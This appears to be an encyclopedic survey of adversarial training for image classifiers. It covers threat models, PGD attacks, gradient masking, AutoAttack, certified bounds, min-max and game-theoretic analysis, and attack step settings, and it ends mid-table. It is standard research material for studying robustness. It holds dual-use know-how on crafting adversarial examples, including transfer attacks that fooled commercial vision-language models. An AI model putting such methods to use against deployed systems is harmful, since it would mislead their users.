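# Adversarial training methods and their limits

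## What adversarial training defends against and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model errs even though the right answer has not changed. During training, a search procedure alters each input to cause the largest error it can within a fixed limit on the change, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later applied it to malware scanners, game-playing agents and language models.

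The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), where a change too small for the eye to notice led the classifier GoogLeNet to label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". A computer stores each pixel of a color photograph as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, and the change shifted each number by the equivalent of one step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County show a similar case, in which a model's output changes from "pig" with 91% confidence to "airliner" with 99%. The usual test for small images allows larger changes of up to 8 steps per number, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

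Random changes of this size almost never have the same effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 of the pixel range made it misread every digit, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on 5%. The gap is wider on photographs. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), small adversarial changes fooled a common network on 93.3% of images, while 2,000 random changes per image, drawn from a ball ten times the size of the attack, caused errors on at most 2.5%.

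Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times the number of values times the average weight size. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and each photograph holds 3,072 values. Moving each value by 8/255 shifts the total by about 96 times the average weight size, whereas random shifts mostly cancel out. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

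### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim of robustness has to state a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, the attacker may usually make any change whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is usually measured by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

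The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms permit different attacks. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single value by half its range. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids that change but lets all 3,072 values move at once, for an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a model can resist attacks under one and fail under the other. Budgets must also be small enough that the correct label still applies to the altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform gray, which no classifier could label.

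In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. Substitutes work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed an altered picture of a washing machine, and a phone app misclassified it through the camera even though they had not consulted the app's model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial vision-language models with images designed to fool public substitutes.

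A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, and its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network may reach 95% clean accuracy but have almost no robust accuracy under a white-box attack with a budget of only 2/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under their hardest attack at 8/255.

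Robust accuracy depends considerably on what the attacker knows. Using the same attack procedure, Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% when the attack had access to the network itself (the white-box setting), 64.2% when it had only a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it had a copy trained on unaltered images. A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless without its threat model, and white-box figures are the right ones to compare unless a deployment actually keeps its model secret.

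### The training loop and where it came from

Each step of adversarial training starts with a batch of labeled images. The program holds the weights fixed and searches, within the budget, for a change to each image that raises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. This search is called the inner attack. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels. Each new batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed. Formally, training seeks the weights that minimize the largest loss any allowed change can cause. The attack is used only during training, so the finished model runs like any other.

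Szegedy and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered pictures until AlexNet, a well-known classifier, labeled every one an ostrich, with an average distortion of 0.0065 of the pixel range. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, note that Biggio and colleagues independently showed in the same period that an attacker could also evade older kinds of classifier. The 2013 paper included an early form of adversarial training, in which the group mixed a continually renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. They wanted to reduce mistakes on ordinary digits, and they got test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network. But each example required a computationally intensive optimization, which made the method impractical at any scale.

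Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits.

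Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it has exceeded it. They trained only on the attacked images. Most later work starts from this method.

### Gradient masking and the defenses that fell

Attacks such as PGD follow gradients, so a defense can make a model look more robust than it is by making its gradients misleading. This is called gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defense in roughly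 this condition. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the usual loss but 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that attacks use. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training held up better because it fits the weights to the worst inputs that the attack can find, whereas the broken defenses left the damaging inputs in place and only made them harder to find.

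Input filtering is a clear example of this weakness. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a stage before it that cleans images or rejects suspicious ones. A cleaning step may have no usable gradient, but a good one returns nearly the same image it received. The attacker can therefore run the filter normally but ignore it when computing gradients, and the resulting directions are accurate enough for the attack to succeed. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy of one image-denoising defense for large photographs to 0%.

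An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defense being tested. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive test, yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from major conferences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed against an earlier defense. The thirteen attacks required no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten every defense, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

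Warning signs of gradient masking include single-step attacks beating multi-step ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and attacks with an unlimited budget failing on some images. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might miss cases, but other researchers used the list as a sufficient test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticized this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs do not cover every form of masking.

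### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Hand-built attacks take expert time and make papers hard to compare, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual training loss. The second runs the same procedure on a loss that does not change when class scores are rescaled, targeting each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search of up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed against a model that masks them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

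Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. The first attack alone left its accuracy at 89.48%, but the full set reduced it to zero. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with others on the list, and the most robust models listed used variations on the same kind of training.

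*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. For each model, it records clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, where the paper appeared and whether training used extra data. If another attack lowers accuracy further, it lists that figure too, and it flags results where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop at prediction time, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

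*VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, used four of its tracks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Robust models in *VanillaBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
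| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

AutoAttack was still the accepted protocol in 2026, though some researchers shorten it. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and tested a quarter of the images, which put its figures about half a point above the leaderboard's. The version of the test therefore matters when two methods differ by less than that.

### Upper bounds and proofs

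Measuring robust accuracy with attacks can overestimate it but never underestimate it. A model is robust on an input only if no allowed change produces an error. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would cause an error. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Computing the exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size because the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer.

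Certified defenses give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no input change under a stated size can alter a given prediction. In one family, surveyed by Brau and colleagues, the designer caps how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the scores can change by no more than the input does, both measured in ℓ2 length, and the winning class leads by 0.5, then no input change shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can alter the prediction. Randomized smoothing instead takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. Both methods prove that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so certified robust accuracy counts only inputs that have a proof and are labeled correctly.

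Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. The attack used during training finds a harmful change to each input, but not necessarily the worst one, so even the training loss can understate the worst case. Occasionally, a model has both an upper bound on its robust accuracy from attacks and a lower bound from proofs. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier trained for certification that had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The bounds are seldom this close for networks not trained for certification, because their provable accuracy is often far below their accuracy under any attack. RobustBench reports only the upper bound.

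## The worst-case loss and the two-player problem behind it

The attack and the weight update in each training step both serve a single optimization problem. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the

minimum over θ of E[ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input such as an image, y is its correct label, and f is the classifier, with weights θ. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, for instance every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The inner maximum is the largest loss any allowed change can produce on one example. E averages this over the data distribution, and the result is the model's robust risk. In practice, training uses an average over a finite set of examples instead.

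The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker sees the finished weights and picks a separate change for every input. If the loss counted errors, the robust risk would equal one minus the true robust accuracy. With cross-entropy, the robust risk instead gives an upper bound on the share of inputs an attacker can fool. A misclassified input has a probability of at most 1/2 on its correct class, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The share is therefore at most the robust risk divided by 0.693, and a robust risk of 0.07 would cap it at about 10%. This bound covers every allowed attack, including ones not yet invented, but only if the maximum is exact.

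### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct, and changing the input by δ adds y(w·δ) to it. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst change under an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every entry by the full ε, so δ = −yε·sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

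Suppose w = (1, −2, 0.5) and an input with label +1 has a margin of 1.0. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3.5. At ε = 0.25, the worst margin is 1.0 − 0.875 = 0.125, so no allowed attack succeeds. At ε = 0.3, the worst change is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which lowers the margin by 1.05 to −0.05 and flips the prediction. The worst margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3.5, or about 0.286. Under an ℓ2 budget, the margin falls by at most ε times the Euclidean length of w, about 2.29, so it stays positive until ε reaches about 0.436.

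With this formula, the two-level problem becomes ordinary training in which every margin is first reduced by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This resembles adding a penalty for large weights, but the reduction happens inside the loss. Under the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), an example whose reduced margin is above 1 adds nothing to the loss, however large the weights are. Networks with several layers have no such formula, so training uses an attack such as PGD to search for a damaging change.

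### Danskin's theorem

Updating the weights requires the gradient of a maximum, but the worst δ itself shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions for differentiating such a maximum. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example and φ(θ) its maximum over S. If S is compact (for a set of perturbations, closed and bounded) and the gradient ∇g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ, then φ has a slope in every direction h, equal to the largest value of h·∇g(θ, δ) among the perturbations that attain the maximum loss. If only one perturbation attains the maximum loss, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of g with that perturbation held fixed.

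This justifies training on the attacked input. The program finds the worst perturbation, treats it as a constant and computes the gradient in the usual way. We can check this for a linear classifier. Differentiating the worst-case margin, y(w·x + b) minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, with respect to w gives yx − ε·sign(w). Fixing δ at −yε·sign(w) and differentiating the ordinary margin gives y(x + δ), which is the same vector because y² = 1. The two agree unless some weight is exactly zero. In that case, changing the corresponding input entry doesn't affect the margin, so many perturbations tie for worst, and the ℓ1 norm is not differentiable.

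Real networks violate the theorem's premises. Most use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues disregarded these kinks because training almost never lands exactly on one. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires an exact maximum, while PGD stops at a local one. They argued that the theorem still applies if S shrinks to a region where the local maximum is the highest point, but the guarantee then covers only an attacker confined to that region. A weight update that lowers the loss there could raise it elsewhere in S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

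When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues mistakenly stated as a corollary that any nonzero gradient at a maximizing perturbation gives such a direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample with a single weight θ. The loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step makes θ negative and increases |θ|.

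In that example, θ = 0 is already optimal, so no step could have helped. Adding a second weight shows the failure more clearly. Suppose the loss is 1 + v + 2uδ, so that the worst-case loss is 1 + v + 2|u|. Starting from u = v = 0, a gradient step of size 0.1 taken at δ = 1 gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1, which raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.3. Averaging the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 instead leaves u at 0, moves v to −0.1 and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.9.

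Latorre and colleagues proposed a method on this principle, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that an update that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a layer that rescales internal activations. Latorre and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this. Near-ties are common in practice. Cevher shows that attacks on one image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. The case for ordinary adversarial training therefore rests on experiments,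 such as the steady fall in the loss on attacked images that Mądry and colleagues recorded during training.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization gives the attacker a budget for the whole dataset. The attacker replaces the data distribution P with the worst distribution Q within a set distance of P. This is often a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move, under the most efficient plan, to turn P into Q. Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so labels stay fixed.

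Whether this equals the pointwise objective depends on how the transport cost is defined. Suppose first that the cost is the farthest distance any mass travels, capped at ε. Every input then moves at most ε, so the average loss under Q cannot exceed the average of the pointwise maxima. Moving each input to the worst point within ε of it attains that average, so the two objectives are equal.

If the limit instead applies to the average distance moved, the attacker can move some inputs less and others more. Take ten inputs that the linear classifier above labels correctly with a margin of 1.0. If each input can move by at most 0.1, none crosses the boundary, because each needs a shift of about 0.286. An average limit of 0.1 allows a total shift of 1.0, enough to push three inputs across the boundary and cause 30% error. For the same ε, the average version is always at least as severe as the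 per-input version.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi replaced the cap on perturbation size with a penalty. For each example, their attacker maximizes the loss at a new point x′ minus γ times a measure of the distance moved, such as half the squared Euclidean distance. If γ is larger than an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in x, the penalized problem is concave and has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. This restores the premises of Danskin's theorem, as long as the network uses smooth units instead of ReLU.

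The penalty form also yields a certificate. If M is the average of the penalized maxima, then the average loss is at most M + γρ under every distribution Q whose transport cost from P is at most ρ. This holds because the loss at a moved point is at most the penalized maximum for its origin plus γ times the transport cost of the move, and these costs average at most ρ. If M = 0.4, γ = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5. However, a γ large enough to make the inner problem concave also keeps the attacker's moves small, so the method is most useful for small perturbations. The certificate also bounds only the average loss, so it doesn't guarantee any individual prediction.

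### Probabilistic robustness

A worst-case objective penalizes a model for a single harmful change, however rare such changes are. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change leaves the prediction correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on both measures, using 229 models and seven datasets. The results below are for a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. The two columns for random changes show the share of changes that did no harm when each pixel value could move by up to 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12.

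| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random, 0.03 | Random, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Worst sampled losses (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

CVaR training samples many random changes and minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction of them. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. This takes 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD.

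For small random noise without an attacker, training on random noise works better than adversarial training and takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training also provides probabilistic robustness, and suggested that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, their figures for random changes count only images that the model labels correctly to begin with, which favors models with low clean accuracy. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison. At 0.03, the network trained on random noise gets about 93% of all test images right under random changes, against 84% for the PGD-trained one. The order reverses somewhere between 0.08 and 0.1, and at 0.12 the figures are 66% and 80%.

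*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) targets probabilistic robustness directly. Its theory is based on the fact that the chance of a random change causing an error is at most the average loss under random changes divided by the smallest loss at which an error can occur. In the practical version, a noisy gradient search generates the training examples, and those with very high loss get slightly less weight. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 80.62% of random changes at a scale of 0.2 were harmless, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. At a scale of 0.1, the gain was only 0.27 points.

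Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. The paper calls this decrease nominal, but it is more than a quarter of the model's worst-case accuracy. The weighting also seems too weak to matter much. At the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 5 counts only half a percent less than one with a loss of zero. Without any weighting, the method still reached 79.81%.

### Equilibria and convergence

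The min-max problem can also be read as a game in which an attacker chooses a perturbation for each input and a trainer chooses the classifier. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. (Self-play, in which an attacking and a defending language model train against each other, uses the same setup.) An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. It is pure if both players make definite choices and mixed if they randomize.

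Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that their version of the game has no pure equilibrium and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. For example, suppose one change to an image fools classifier A, another fools classifier B, and no change fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier will run always succeeds. If the defender chooses between A and B by coin toss after the attacker has committed to a change, either change works only half the time.

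That result assumed an attacker who does not randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both players randomize and proved that the game has no duality gap. The lowest risk the trainer can guarantee therefore equals the highest the attacker can force, so approximate equilibria always exist. They also gave the first algorithms for learning a mixture close to an equilibrium. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that many general methods for finding mixed equilibria do not carry over to this game, because they assume an unconstrained space, whereas the attacker has to stay within a budget.

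Even when a pure equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers in a game where the attacker and the classifier take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last move. The paper defines a feature as non-robust if its average value for a class is no larger than ε, which means the attacker can cancel or reverse it. For example, a feature might average 0.01 for class +1 and −0.01 for class −1, with ε = 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts the class +1 average to −0.01, and the retrained classifier makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the class +1 average from its original 0.01 up to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. With enough features like this, the weights never converge.

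Balcan and colleagues simulated 2,000 non-robust features alongside one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating updates to the attack and the classifier produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimizing the exact worst-case loss, using the formula from the linear case, produced one with 70% clean and robust accuracy.

The game has a pure equilibrium with a unique classifier, which gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. At the equilibrium, the attacker moves the average of each non-robust feature only as far as zero, which leaves the trainer nothing to learn from that feature. Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium because their attacker leaves an input alone when a change would not alter the prediction. The attacker in the newer game perturbs every input, as standard adversarial training does.

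This matters more in practice when the weights move further between attacks. When Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, taking a single gradient step per attack gave about the same robust accuracy as the exact method. A second step lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack for every weight update, so it is closer to the single-step case.

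Researchers have also proved that adversarial training converges, but their proofs concern extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly move from their random starting values and whose output is almost a linear function of the weights. The outer minimization then behaves much like a convex problem, though the inner maximization remains hard. Gao, Cai and colleagues showed in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that training such networks brings the loss under the chosen attack close to the best robust loss near the starting point.

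Their proof requires a network width that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues reduced this to polynomial growth for two-layer ReLU networks, provided the training inputs are well separated compared with the budget. Both results concern the loss on training examples and do not show that the network will be robust on new ones.

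### The non-zero-sum argument

The game is zero-sum only if both players use the same loss, and Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that they should not. The real objective is the classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful gradient. Training therefore substitutes cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. It makes sense for the trainer to lower this bound but not for the attacker to raise it, because the bound can go up while the error stays at zero.

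Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the rest with 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the successful attack.

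Robey and colleagues proposed that the attacker instead maximize the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. This difference is positive exactly when the attack succeeds, and it has usable gradients. The attacker runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, and the trainer then minimizes cross-entropy on it as before. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image, while PGD needs one. Mianjy and Arora had the attacker maximize a "reflected" cross-entropy, an approach Robey and colleagues describe as similar in spirit, and obtained convergence guarantees for two-class problems.

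The argument's logic is sound, but it applies only to problems with more than two classes and high losses under attack, such as CIFAR-10. With two classes, the conflict disappears because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls. The conflict also does no harm if the true worst-case loss on an input is below ln 2, since no allowed change can then cause an error.

Even there, the measured effect is small. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with both kinds of loss, and its accuracy was 46.8% under a loss based on score differences, a point higher than under cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues tested their new training method against a strong version of PGD. Its best checkpoint had 44.32% robust accuracy, against 44.36% for standard training. The gap was larger at the final checkpoint, where the new method had 44.12% and standard training had 42.62%. The new method mainly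 helped by preventing robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training that Robey and colleagues blame on the attacker's loss.

When used to test models, the new attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models from RobustBench. But AutoAttack's targeted attack, run alone for the same number of steps, did at least as well on all nine.

The trainer's side of the argument is also open to question. A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimizing it for each input also minimizes the error. Robey and colleagues cite a 2020 claim by Bao and colleagues that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. Awasthi and colleagues disputed that claim in 2021. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so if the claim holds, fixing the attacker's loss may not be enough.

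Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), again argues for two separate objectives, but common practice has not adopted them. All six adversarial training methods in *PRBench* still find perturbations by maximizing either the cross-entropy or, as in TRADES, the difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked inputs.

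## The attack used during training

Most adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close variant to find damaging perturbations. Several settings of this search affect how robust the trained model is.

### PGD step by step

PGD starts from a random perturbation δ within the budget ε and repeats one update a fixed number of times. For an ℓ∞ budget and a step size α, the update is

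δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x + δ. Using only the sign moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient. This is the steepest direction under the ℓ∞ norm, and it makes the step size easy to choose. The clipping is the projection, which moves any entry outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

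Take an image with two pixels, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b gives a loss of 1 + 0.1a + 0.02b + 0.02b², so the gradient is (0.1, 0.02 + 0.04b). The random start is (5, −3).

| Step | Gradient | Before projection | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (5, −3) | 1.62 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.10) | (7, −5) | (7, −5) | 2.10 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.18) | (9, −7) | (8, −7) | 2.64 |
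| 3 | (0.1, −0.26) | (10, −9) | (8, −8) | 2.92 |

Further steps change nothing. But a run that starts at (5, 3) ends at (8, 8) with a loss of 3.24, so the run in the table stopped at a local maximum.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Later work settled on ten steps of the same size, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses that setting.

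### The first-order adversary

To test how much the starting point matters on real networks, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped between them.

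From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They reasoned that since PGD reaches about the same loss from any start, other first-order attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses, so training that lowers the loss at PGD's maxima should protect against them too. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist. They expected attackers without access to gradients to do worse, since such attackers have less information.

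The starting point can matter even when the losses fall in a narrow range. Their MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against a single 40-step run and 90.4% when the attacker could pick the best of 20 runs. For an image near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the prediction. PGD can also produce a narrow range of losses without finding the highest loss within reach. Croce and Hein attacked the same networks with PGD at seven fixed step sizes and with their own version, which halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. This version always reached a higher loss, while fixed-step runs tended to level off too early.

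How much better other gradient attacks do than PGD depends on the network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and about 44% under AutoAttack, so the conjecture holds up well for this network. The gap is similar for recent models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack to save compute, because accuracy under PGD tends to be only about one point higher.

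A network can resist PGD in a test and still be vulnerable to another gradient-based attack. In 2019, Zhang and Wang trained a network with a different kind of adversarial example. Its accuracy was 64.42% when Croce and Hein attacked the cross-entropy but 37.29% when they attacked differences between class scores. The conjecture is therefore plausible only for networks trained on PGD examples, and even then it depends on the loss that PGD maximizes.

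On MNIST, an attack without gradients beat a gradient attack, contrary to the assumption that such attacks do worse. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%. Their strongest PGD attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, had reduced it to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks were stronger, as expected. Accuracy was 44.28% under the best single gradient attack and 53.10% under Square Attack.

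Gradient attacks are also still improving. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. When judged over a range of budgets, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defenses under the ℓ∞ norm and 12 of 13 under ℓ2. They point out that a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how far its result is from the true worst case.

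### Number of steps, step size and restarts

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with attacks of different lengths and tested the networks with a strong mix of attacks, some of them from AutoAttack. The last column gives results for training with 500,000 extra images.

| Training steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images |
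|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

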